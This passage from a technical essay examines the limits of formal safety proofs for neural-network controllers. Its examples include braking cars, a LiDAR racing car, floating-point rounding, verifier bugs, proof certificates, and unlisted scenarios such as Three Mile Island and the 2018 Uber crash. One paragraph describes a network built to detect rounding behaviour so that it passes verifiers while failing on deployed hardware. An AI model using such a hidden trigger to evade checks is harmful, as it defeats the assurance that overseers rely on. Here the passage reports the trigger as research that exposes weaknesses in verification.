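The speed limit is therefore twice the available braking, which gives 16 m/s on the dry road, as before, and 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) on the wet road.

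The new proof covers every road surface, but engineers still have to supply a value of b that the available braking never falls below on the real road. A pessimistic value makes the car very slow. If they allow for ice with b = 1 m/s², the speed limit is 2 m/s. If the car estimates the grip as it drives, the proof depends on that estimate.

### A verified racing car in a real hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested how well such a proof carries over to a real machine, a small autonomous racing car that drives through hallways with right-angle turns. The car's LiDAR sensor measures how far each laser ray travels before it hits something, and a neural network uses these distances to set the steering angle. The throttle stays constant, giving a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

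The researchers wrote equations for the car's motion and for the length each ray should have, given the car's position and the walls. They then trained twelve networks that each used 21 rays. They trained half with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the algorithm used for the emergency-braking controller in the third section, and half with TD3, a more stable successor.

For ten of the twelve networks, the reachability tool Verisig proved that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. It ran out of time on the other two. The full sensor has 1,081 rays, far more than Verisig could handle. Verisig almost completed the proof for one network with 41 rays and failed with 61.

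Each of the twelve networks then drove ten seven-second runs in a real hallway with the same dimensions. The researchers first covered most of the reflective surfaces, then repeated the runs with them uncovered.

| Training algorithm | Units per layer | Networks verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
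| DDPG | 128 | 2 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3 | 128 | 3 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The ten verified networks were safe in 90 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered and 64 of 100 with them uncovered. One network crashed in all ten of its uncovered runs. The researchers counted a run as unsafe only if the car hit a wall, a much weaker requirement than the 0.3-metre clearance they had proved.

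The main cause was the LiDAR. When a ray strikes a shiny surface, it can bounce away without returning, and the sensor reports open space in that direction. The equations for the rays did not include such reflections. They were otherwise accurate, since more than 90% of the rays that did return were within 5 centimetres of the predicted length.

To confirm the explanation, the researchers removed five random rays around the turn in simulation. Four of the networks then finished 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of their simulated runs safely, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs each in the uncovered hallway. The researchers could reproduce the fault, but they could not train a network to withstand it with the algorithms they had.

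Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when no rays go missing. But the two unverified networks also did well in the covered hallway, with 19 safe runs out of 20, so the results support the ray equations more strongly than they support the value of verification.

### Cameras and estimation errors

The length of a LiDAR ray can be calculated with simple geometry, but no comparable formula gives a camera image, which also depends on the light, the weather, dirt on the lens and the texture of every visible object. It is therefore hard to specify the set of camera images that a proof should cover. A set that allows each pixel of one photograph to change slightly covers electronic noise but not a shadow, which changes many pixels a lot. If the pixels may change enough to include shadows, the set also contains pictures of different scenes, and no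 controller could respond correctly to all of them.

One way around this is to model the camera with a second neural network that generates images, as in the emergency-braking system that CLIPPER analysed. The proof then covers only images that this network can generate. Another way is to leave out the images. Many controllers estimate the state, such as the distance to an obstacle, and then calculate a command from the estimate. Engineers can assume that the estimate is never wrong by more than a stated amount and prove safety for every error up to that amount.

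Suppose the braking car's distance estimate can be wrong by up to one metre. If the estimate is always one metre too long, a car that starts 32 metres from the obstacle at 16 m/s brakes slightly too gently and hits it at about 0.5 m/s after 7.2 seconds. Subtracting one metre from every estimate before it reaches the network prevents this, because the network then never receives a distance longer than the true one and brakes at least as hard as the original proof requires. But the car may then stop up to two metres short.

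*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the same idea to more complicated systems. It combines the controller, sensor and estimator into one closed loop whose only outside inputs are physical disturbances and estimation errors, then assumes the worst values of both at every moment. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* divides the possible states into a grid and works backward from the end of the scenario to calculate, for each grid point, the smallest safety margin that a run from there could reach. A positive margin means the state is safe. If the controller is a neural network, α,β-CROWN first bounds its commands over all the estimates that the error allows.

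In a test with a simulated rover, the set-based tool NNV flagged a region as possibly unsafe that was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one the grid method found. Random simulation missed many states from which a conventional controller could crash, even with 10,000 runs from each grid point. However, the grid method suits only systems with few state variables. With 101 points per variable, three variables need about a million grid points, and four need about a hundred million. The method's solution is also a numerical approximation, so a strict proof would have to account for the error between grid points.

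Lin and colleagues also studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 20 seconds. The researchers took their error bounds from a test set of images made in a flight simulator.

With bounds wide enough for 99.68% of the observed errors, the analysis found the aircraft safe. With bounds wide enough for 99.7%, it found that the aircraft could leave the runway, although the researchers could restore safety by changing the steering formula's settings. So the result depends on a very small difference in the assumed errors. The bounds also come from simulated images, and a camera network may make larger errors on a real runway. Nobody knows beforehand how wide the bounds must be to cover every error that occurs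 in operation, although Lin and colleagues point out that engineers can always choose bounds that are wide enough.

### Late commands

The continuous braking model assumes that the network reads its sensors and the brakes respond without delay. If the brakes start half a second late and then work as modelled, the car that starts 32 metres away at 16 m/s travels 8 metres before it begins to slow, and it hits the obstacle at about 0.3 m/s.

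As with the wet road, engineers can include the delay in the description. The car must still be in the invariant set when the brakes begin to work, so for a delay of half a second it must start at least 2.5v metres away, or 40 metres at 16 m/s. A proof for the longest permitted delay usually covers shorter ones. For example, the highway rules in the previous section require the car to react at least once every T seconds. The racing-car model is less flexible because it uses exactly ten sensor readings per second. In either case, engineers need separate evidence that the onboard computer always meets its deadline, even when it is busy with other tasks.

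### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers analyse a network that calculates with exact real numbers. But a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, normally in a *floating-point* format, and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 from the result gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of operations can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

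These differences are usually tiny, so they matter mainly when a proof has little margin. The braking network commands at least 5.5 m/s² where the property requires 5, so an error of a millionth doesn't violate it. The barrier certificate for the same network has no margin, because h′ is exactly 0 on the boundary. If rounding makes the command slightly too low, the car leaves the invariant set. Any resulting collision would be extremely slow, but the proof no longer holds as written. A straight boundary with a different slope would not help, so engineers would have to make the network brake slightly harder.

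An attacker can make the difference much larger. *No Soundness in the Real World* took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added units that detect how the computer rounds. The modified network classified 98.11% of test images correctly under some conditions and 0.11% under others. With one version, on the same graphics processor and software, accuracy was 0.11% when the computer processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. All ten verifier configurations tested missed the version that reacts to the number format and the hardest version that reacts to the order of addition.

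Verifiers usually guard against their own rounding errors by *outward rounding*. They round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the exact result. But the range may not contain the deployed network's result. Suppose a unit adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and finally subtracts 2⁵³. In that order, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives exactly 512, and a verifier that follows the same order computes the range [512, 512]. If the deployed program starts with 2⁵³ instead, rounding removes each 1 as the program adds it, and the result is 0.

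*No Soundness in the Real World* proves that outward rounding covers the deployed network if the computer always performs its operations in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding rules. The paper also mentions fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. Both methods require engineers to set details of the deployed software that a network file normally leaves unspecified.

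Another option is to verify the program code itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% and an incorrect one for 3%. In one example, the function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. A verifier that works with real numbers would prove that SoftSign never decreases, but the deployed code would violate that property.

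Because of this difference, a proof and a counterexample can both be correct, one for the exact network and the other for the program. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new rule for such cases. If a counterexample is valid only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the network's output, the tool that found it still earns full points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools for claiming a proof.

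### False proofs from faulty verifiers

A verifier can use a sound method and still give false proofs because of a programming error. Such errors are hard to notice because, if one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, there may be no way to tell whether the result is correct. At the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a vision transformer benchmark, and those results later turned out to be unsound.

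Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of questions with known answers, to expose such errors. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers for a few chosen inputs but correct answers around them. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that strong automated searches failed to find. The property is false in each of these cases, so a verifier that claims to prove it has a bug.

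Three of the four tested verifiers reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on two networks with layers that average neighbouring values. The error was in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. Its code was written for an averaging window that moves by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different distance. Because both tools relied on this code, their agreement did not independently confirm the results. The developers have fixed the bug.

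The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29 false proofs on three other networks. Its developers suspect the connection to an external optimisation program but have not found the exact cause. The 2024 version and PyRAT produced no false proofs, but neither could analyse the transformers.

In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT received eight penalties on a newer set of SoundnessBench questions, and α,β-CROWN, which won overall again, received one. The organisers also penalise invalid counterexamples, so not every penalty means a false proof. Some claims remain hard to judge, such as the ACT tool's result that all 200 properties in a set of transformer questions hold. The next best tool proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. Its result may be correct, but Marabou's looked much the same in 2023.

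### Proofs that another program can check

Verifying the code of a mature verifier would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). It is more practical to have the verifier output a *proof certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

In the second section, one of the four cases for the property a ≥ 5 had the first unit active and the second inactive, so that a = v − 0.25d. A counterexample in that case would have to satisfy these three conditions:

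| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| −v ≤ −18 | 1 |
| d ≤ 50 | 0.25 |
| v − 0.25d ≤ 5 | 1 |

If we multiply each condition by its multiplier and add the results, the variables cancel and leave 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. The three multipliers are therefore a certificate that this case contains no counterexample. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checker has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel and that the right-hand side is below zero. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

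A full proof is a tree in which each branching point records a case split and each end point must contain a contradiction like the one above (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). If a rounding error led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at an end point and the user receives a warning (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022).

The checker itself could contain errors. The first checker for Marabou's certificates was an ordinary C++ program, so its users had to trust its code and arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and presents proofs of the mathematical results that the new checker relies on. A checked certificate could close a gap in the vancomycin proof, which accepts Marabou's answer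 without checking it.

Certificates make verification slower. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) says this is because the proofs take up a lot of memory and verifiers have to switch off some of their optimisations while recording them. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even a checked certificate covers only the network and the conditions in the file, so it would not show that the road was wet or that the car's computer added numbers in a different order.

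### Why retraining voids a proof

A proof applies only to the weights that engineers checked. Suppose retraining changes the braking network's weight on distance from 0.25 to 0.3, so that z = v − 0.3d. On the boundary of the invariant set, the network now commands 0.4v, but the proof requires 0.5v. A car that starts 32 metres away at 16 m/s hits the obstacle after seven seconds, at about 0.2 m/s. If the weight changes to 0.2 instead, the network brakes harder and the certificate remains valid. Engineers therefore have to repeat the check after retraining to find out whether the certificate still holds.

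A proof for one network does not carry over to another trained the same way. Ivanov and colleagues used DDPG to train three networks of each size in the same way, and Verisig could verify only two of the three at each size. Weights can also change without further training, for example when engineers convert them to a shorter number format to suit a small processor.

A controller that keeps adjusting its weights while it operates, which is called *online learning*, would need a new check after every update. Verisig took between 1 and 6.5 hours on average to check each slice of the racing car's starting positions, and each verified controller had 40 or 100 slices. With online learning, the weights would change long before such a check could finish.

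A control envelope remains valid after retraining, so engineers only have to check whether the new network stays within it. That check took up to five and a half hours for each aircraft network in the previous section, which is practical for an occasional update but far too slow for continuous learning.

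## Why can the analysis of listed scenarios not cover unlisted ones?

Suppose the verifier has no bugs and the scenario is described accurately, so the road is dry, the sensors are exact and the brakes respond at once. The certificate for the braking car then proves that a car travelling at 16 m/s never hits a stationary obstacle 32 metres ahead. But if the obstacle is a cyclist riding towards the car at 5 m/s, the two collide after 2.3 seconds. The proof is still correct, but its equations describe only a stationary obstacle, and no listed scenario includes a moving one.

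### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that a proof holds for a set of cases, and that engineers write this set in variables they have chosen. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) expresses this in the notation of formal verification as

E, M ⊨ P

which means that the system M has the property P in the environment E. For the braking car, M is the network, P is the absence of a collision, and E contains everything else in the description, including the equation d′ = −v. If E changes, the engineers need a new proof.

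The second premise is that any harmful scenario left after a successful proof lies outside the set, because the proof establishes that the controller avoids the specified harm in every scenario inside it. The remaining scenario may involve a value outside the listed ranges, such as a start at 30 metres. It may depend on something the model has no variable for, such as the cyclist's speed. Or it may cause a harm that the specification omits. The braking specification covers only collisions with the obstacle ahead, so a controller could satisfy it and still brake hard enough to cause a crash with the lorry behind.

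A situation that nobody imagined can still lie inside the set. A proof that covers stationary obstacles covers a sofa in the road just as it covers a parked car, even if the engineers never thought of a sofa.

The third premise is that nothing follows about cases outside the set unless a further premise links them to the cases inside. For example, a proof that covers only stationary obstacles is valid both on a road where every obstacle is stationary and on a road that has the same stationary obstacles but also some that move towards the car. The car could be safe on the first road and unsafe on the second, so someone who knows only that the proof succeeded can't tell whether the car is safe on the road it is using.

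For a learned controller in an open environment, such as a public road, usually nobody has proved the further premise needed to extend the analysis from listed scenarios to unlisted ones. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) calls it "inherently impossible" to model unknown aspects of the environment, so designers have to rely on their expectations of what could happen. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to define all the variables that a model would need.

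A proof about listed scenarios therefore does not, by itself, show whether the controller is safe in unlisted ones. The controller might be safe in many of them, but showing this requires other evidence.

### Unlisted values, combinations and variables

Whether engineers can fix the problem by enlarging the set depends on why a scenario is missing from it.

The easiest gap to close is an *unlisted value* of a variable that the model already contains, such as a start at 40 metres when the listed range begins at 60. An engineer can widen the range and repeat the analysis, as in the third section, to find either a proof of safety or a crash.

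An *unlisted combination* involves values that the engineers have considered separately but not together. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 16 m/s, 41 metres from a stationary obstacle. It avoids the obstacle on a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², and also on a dry road if the brakes start half a second late. On the wet road with late brakes, it hits the obstacle after 4.7 seconds, at about 1.5 m/s. Separate proofs for the wet road and the late brakes would succeed without covering this crash.

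In principle, a single analysis can cover all combinations if it lets every variable range over all its values at the same time. But the computation required rises steeply with the number of variables, as described in earlier sections. The combined set also contains many cases that are much harder than any in the separate sets, so the controller may fail the combined analysis even if it passed each separate one.

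An *unmodelled variable* is different, because no enlargement of the set brings it in. The braking model describes the world with two numbers, d and v. Let w be the speed at which the obstacle approaches. The equations then become

d′ = −v − w  and  v′ = −a.

On the boundary of the invariant set, where d = 2v, the network still commands a = 0.5v, because it receives only d and v. The certificate h = 0.5d − v therefore changes at the rate

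h′ = 0.5d′ − v′ = 0.5(−v − w) + 0.5v = −0.5w.

The proof requires h′ to be zero or positive there. But h′ is negative for every w above zero, so the certificate fails even for an obstacle that approaches at walking pace. The table shows the results for a car that starts on the boundary, 32 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 16 m/s.

| Speed of the obstacle, w (m/s) | Time until the collision (s) | Speed of the car at the collision (m/s) | Closing speed (m/s) |
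|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no collision | – | – |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

A different certificate would not help. This network slows the car more and more gently and never quite stops it in front of the obstacle. If the obstacle keeps moving toward the car, every run that starts with the car moving ends in a collision, whatever the starting distance.

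The original analysis would have missed these crashes even if it had covered every distance from zero to a thousand kilometres and every speed a car can reach, because it only included cases where w is zero. In a three-dimensional graph of d, v and w, those cases all lie in the plane where w is zero. Widening the ranges of d and v covers more of that plane but adds no cases where w is nonzero.

Once somebody thinks of w, an engineer can add it to the model, and an approaching obstacle becomes an unlisted value like any other. The calculation above took three lines, but nothing in the first model showed that it was needed.

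### Could engineers verify everything the sensors can report?

A sensor has a limited range. If the car can only measure distances from 0 to 200 metres and speeds from 0 to 60 m/s, every situation, however strange, reaches the network as a pair of numbers within those limits. Engineers could verify the network for all such pairs, and no situation could produce an input they hadn't checked.

Computing what the network commands is easy when it has only two inputs, but the result doesn't show whether the command is right. Consider an input of 20 metres and 10 m/s, for which the network brakes at 5 m/s². If the obstacle is stationary, that command keeps the car on the boundary of the invariant set, and the car never reaches the obstacle. If the obstacle is approaching at 5 m/s, the same input and command lead to a collision after 1.8 seconds, whereas full braking would have stopped the car with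 7.5 metres to spare. The correct command depends on the obstacle's motion, which the input does not include.

More sensors reduce this difficulty. A radar could measure w, and a network trained to use it could brake harder for approaching obstacles. However, a child hidden behind a parked van gives the same readings as a parked van with nobody behind it, so even a complete check of the inputs cannot distinguish some dangerous situations from harmless ones.

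Engineers could respond by requiring the network to assume the worst about everything it cannot measure, which means enlarging the disturbance set W from the first section. This covers some causes that nobody listed. If the analysis allows the car's deceleration to fall short of the command by up to 1 m/s² for any reason, it covers a tailwind, a downhill slope and worn brake pads. But it covers a cause only if that cause acts through a term in the model and its effect stays within the limit.

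The limit is hard to choose. In the hardest case in the original starting set, the car is 60 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 24 m/s. Full braking stops it in three seconds, over 36 metres. An obstacle approaching at more than 8 m/s covers the remaining 24 metres in less than three seconds. So once the disturbance set includes obstacles faster than 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h, no controller that can only brake satisfies the specification. Good and bad controllers then both fail the analysis, so engineers cannot use it to choose between them.

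*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* describes the same problem in larger models. If engineers include every behaviour an environment might show, the verifier is likely to report so many spurious failures that its results are useless in practice. If they exclude some behaviours to avoid this, the analysis again covers only the behaviours they have listed as possible.

### How far does a proof reach beyond its own edge?

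A property proved with a safety margin should also hold slightly outside the set. If a function has a *Lipschitz constant* L, changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most L times that amount. A property that holds on the set with margin m therefore also holds within a distance m/L of the set.

As shown in the second section, the braking network commands at least 5.5 m/s² for distances from 40 to 50 metres and speeds from 18 to 20 m/s. The property requires 5 m/s², which leaves a margin of 0.5 m/s². The command changes by at most 0.25 m/s² per metre of distance, so the property must also hold for another 0.5/0.25 = 2 metres. The guarantee can be extended only this far, because at 18 m/s the network commands exactly 5 m/s² at 52 metres and the property fails at greater distances.

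Extending a result about the closed loop is much harder, because a small difference at the start can grow throughout the run. The standard bound multiplies the starting difference by up to e^(LT) after T seconds, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the equations of motion. For the braking car, L is about 1.43, so the factor after ten seconds is about 1.5 million. The car that starts 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s is 1.1 metres from it after ten seconds. Dividing that margin by 1.5 million shows that the result is guaranteed to extend less than a thousandth of a millimetre from that starting point.

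The braking car is far more tolerant than this, since it is also safe from the same distance at 24 m/s. An engineer could show that with a tighter calculation of how nearby runs diverge. But that calculation is a reachability analysis of a larger starting set, so it again extends the list of scenarios and still covers nothing outside it.

The constant also has to refer to a variable that somebody has named. For the approaching obstacle, h′ falls by 0.5 for each metre per second of w, and its margin on the boundary is zero. The certificate covers values of w up to the margin divided by 0.5, which is zero, so it does not extend to any approaching obstacle. Nobody could do this calculation before adding w to the model.

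### Bounding scenarios

Nuclear engineers have a more powerful method, the bounding sequences described in the first section. If a plant withstands the most severe sequence in a group of similar events, the analysis covers the whole group, including events that nobody has listed.

The method works when severity is *monotone*, meaning that a change in one direction always makes the outcome worse or leaves it the same. The braking network has this property for the original starting set, because a closer or faster start is never safer. The worst case is therefore the corner at 60 metres and 24 m/s. If the car avoids the obstacle in a single run from that corner, it avoids it from every start in the rectangle, so no set-based analysis is needed.

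But analysts have to establish that severity is monotone, and it is easy to assume this wrongly. On 28 March 1979, for example, a pressure-relief valve at the Three Mile Island 2 nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania opened and failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. Engineers call this a *small-break loss-of-coolant accident*. The worst loss-of-coolant accident they had considered was the sudden break of a very large pipe.

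According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), regulators and the industry had asked what the worst possible equipment failure was, and had studied large pipe breaks diligently. Many came to believe that if a plant could control a large break, they did not need to analyse lesser accidents. This seems reasonable in terms of pipe size, since a small hole loses water more slowly than a large one.

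The slowness of a small break turned out to be the problem because it leaves time for people to act, whereas a large break develops so fast that automatic equipment has to respond. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light for the valve showed only that the control system had signaled it to close. The operators believed that the valve was closed, and the leak continued for more than two hours. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The commission concluded that the event would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling running. Instead, the reactor core was severely damaged, although the radiation released had a negligible effect on people's physical health.

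The outcome depended on what the operators believed as well as on the size of the break, and it did not get steadily worse as the break got larger. An analysis of a large break hardly needs a variable for the operators' beliefs.

The Three Mile Island accident also involved an unlisted combination of failures. Applicants for a reactor licence had to analyse accidents with a single failure, but not accidents in which two components fail independently. The operators' training had the same gap, because their simulator could not reproduce the signs they saw that morning, when the measured water level rose while the coolant pressure fell. The classification of equipment also had a gap. The relief valve did not count as "safety-related" because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and the second valve did not count because the first was in front of it.

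The accident could have been foreseen. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer and member of the commission, pointed out in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that engineers knew an accident of this type was possible and had analysed and predicted it. The commission's own findings support him. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier warned that operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling in a similar incident and that the same error could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, but no new instructions followed.

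The President's Commission found that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had paid too little attention to breaks of this size when it reviewed licences. The scenario was therefore missing from the licensing analyses, even though some people knew about it. Better communication can fix this kind of omission, but only if someone already knows about the scenario. Whether a scenario is neglected or unknown, a proof about the listed scenarios does not cover it, just as the analyses of large breaks did not cover this accident.

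### When a list can cover everything

An analysis can cover every scenario when engineers can show that nothing outside the model affects the result. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* contrasts self-driving cars with two successes of traditional verification: device drivers and the protocols that keep copies of data consistent inside a computer. Both have a well-defined interface with their environment, which can send only certain messages, so a verifier can consider every sequence of them.

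A learned controller could be in a similar position. Suppose the braking car is a warehouse shuttle on a straight, fenced track with a fixed buffer at the end. It always starts at least 32 metres from the buffer, and its motor cannot push it beyond 16 m/s, so every trip begins inside the invariant set. The fence keeps people and vehicles out, and the rails prevent the shuttle from turning. If the brakes and sensors work as described, the proof covers every trip the shuttle can make.

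Because of the fence, the engineers can assume that nothing else can get onto the track, instead of relying on nobody having thought of anything else. Inspectors can check and maintain that condition. It can still fail, for example if a worker leaves a trolley on the track, but the engineers need to confirm only a few physical facts, and they can do so without knowing anything about the network. The low-dimensional model also helps, because a verifier can cover all combinations of two variables. Neither condition is enough alone. The braking model has only two variables on a public road too, but there is no fence there to keep other things out.

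Road engineers try to do something similar by restricting where an automated system may operate. They call the permitted conditions the *operational design domain*, such as divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. If the analysis covered the whole domain and the car never left it, unlisted scenarios outside it would not matter.

It is difficult to know whether the car is inside its domain. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that lets drivers take their hands off the steering wheel within its domain. Learned perception software helps determine whether the conditions hold. If it wrongly indicates that they do, the system may signal that drivers can let go just when they need to steer. The researchers rate the possible injuries as severe but usually survivable,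 and call for different kinds of sensors to confirm that the car is inside its domain.

So the boundary around the listed scenarios, the operational design domain, can depend on a learned component that makes mistakes. It also restricts only the type of road and the conditions, for example by excluding motorways and snow, so a vehicle that stays within it can still encounter a mattress that falls from the vehicle in front.

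### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

The first pedestrian death involving an automated test car shows how a design assumption can leave a common situation uncovered. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

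The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 20 m/s. The software then had to classify her and predict her path, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not account for pedestrians who do that. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, changing back and forth several times.

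Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the record of the object's earlier positions. Without that record, it often treated the woman as stationary, and at other times predicted that she would travel along the next lane in the direction of traffic, as a car or bicycle there normally would. It might have predicted a crossing in the middle of the road if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

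The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had added a one-second pause before emergency braking because they worried about false alarms, and they expected the human operator to take over. After the pause, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was moving at 39 miles per hour (about 17 m/s).

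The car could still have stopped while the software was changing its labels for the pedestrian. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was about 74 metres away. The software limited both the braking, to 7 m/s², and how quickly it could build up, but a car at 20 m/s can stop in roughly 42 metres even with those limits. A proof that the car brakes in time for every object whose path it predicts correctly could have been valid, but it would not have covered this pedestrian.

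The controller was only partly at fault. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its risk assessment and supervision of operators. The company had switched off the car's original collision-warning and emergency-braking systems without fully replacing their functions. The pedestrian's own behaviour and weak oversight by the state of Arizona also contributed.

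Every driver knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks, so this scenario was foreseeable. The case is evidence that a development team can leave a well-known situation out of its design, and that the omission can affect detection, prediction and braking at once. It is only weak evidence that some hazards cannot be foreseen.

### Do conventional controllers have the same problem?

The argument in this section does not depend on how the controller was designed. Suppose an engineer replaces the braking network with the rule a = v²/(2d), the deceleration that stops a car exactly at a stationary obstacle. The engineer can prove this rule safe for a stationary obstacle, but the proof fails for an approaching one, for the same reason as before.

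Learning makes the problem worse in two ways. First, it removes one informal way of finding unlisted scenarios. An engineer who reads v²/(2d) can recognise the formula for stopping at a fixed point and ask what happens if the point moves, but cannot identify such assumptions from the weights of a large network.

The second is that a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network using only the states its simulated runs visit. Rare situations barely affect the average reward, so training does little to correct the network's response to them. Prebet and colleagues found this with their first highway controller, whose training had rarely included hard braking by the car in front. If the simulator cannot produce a situation at all, the network's response to it is a by-product of training on other situations. A hand-written rule can also be wrong in rare states, but their rarity alone does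 not make it worse.

When a controller keeps learning, it changes until its safety proof no longer applies. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) points out that the environmental conditions the proof assumes also change during operation.

Researchers studying learned control for nuclear reactors describe this limit in their own results. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained networks to adjust the boron concentration in a simulated pressurised water reactor as electricity demand changes. Boron absorbs neutrons, so adding it slows the reaction. The networks were trained to imitate an existing controller, not by reinforcement learning. That controller repeatedly predicts the reactor's behaviour and solves an optimisation problem to find the best command.

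The safety limit required the balance of power between the upper and lower halves of the core to stay within 5 percentage points of a reference value. The researchers trained the networks on 260 simulated 48-hour periods, with another 100 added for each network, and tested them on 1,000 new ones. Acting alone, the four versions of the network kept the balance within the limit throughout 92.2% to 97.8% of the test periods, while the original controller did so in all 1,000. In one failure, demand from the grid had been rising when it suddenly fell, and the network let the balance drift below the limit.

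These failures occurred in new test periods, which the researchers drew from the same distribution as the training data. They state that this is not "a strict out-of-distribution evaluation". Demand varied from run to run, while the reactor itself stayed the same. The results therefore give a failure rate for the kinds of day that the simulator generates, but not for a stuck valve or a faulty sensor.

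The researchers also tested a safer arrangement, in which the original controller uses the network's output as the starting point for its own optimisation. Three of the four versions then stayed within the limit in every test period, and the fourth did so in 99.6% of them. This is a large improvement, but the optimisation relies on equations for the same simulated reactor. If the real reactor behaved in a way that those equations omit, both the network's output and the controller's correction could be wrong.

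More training data does not remove the limit if it comes from the same source. *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained to choose control-rod movements for a simulated reactor. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 scenarios, the share of runs that ended within 1% of the target power rose from 6% to 92%, and errors of more than 10% disappeared from the sampled scenarios. All of these scenarios represented normal operation, and the paper states that its results do not yet address abnormal operation or sensor faults. Another 100,000 normal scenarios would make the model's performance in normal operation more certain, but would not show how it responds to a faulty sensor.

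## What can be done about scenarios nobody has listed?

Engineers can search for missing scenarios before deployment, estimate how often new ones will occur, and add protection that works even when the network behaves unexpectedly. These measures help, but they don't extend a proof about listed scenarios to every scenario.

### Hazard analysis on paper

The easiest way to search for unlisted scenarios is a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which needs no computer. A team takes each thing a system is supposed to do and combines it with keywords such as "no", "late" and "after". For example, the braking car's brakes are supposed to deliver the commanded deceleration. Combining this function with "no" gives a brake failure, and combining it with "late" gives the half-second delay that caused a crash in an earlier section.

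The keywords are more useful if the team also applies them to the model's assumptions. For example, applying "not" to the assumption that the obstacle is stationary gives a moving obstacle. A team could therefore have found the oncoming cyclist mechanically if somebody had written that assumption down.

The method fails for assumptions that nobody noticed making. The work also grows quickly when analysts consider combinations of deviations. Twenty assumptions and three keywords give 60 single deviations, but 1,710 pairs of deviations from two different assumptions.

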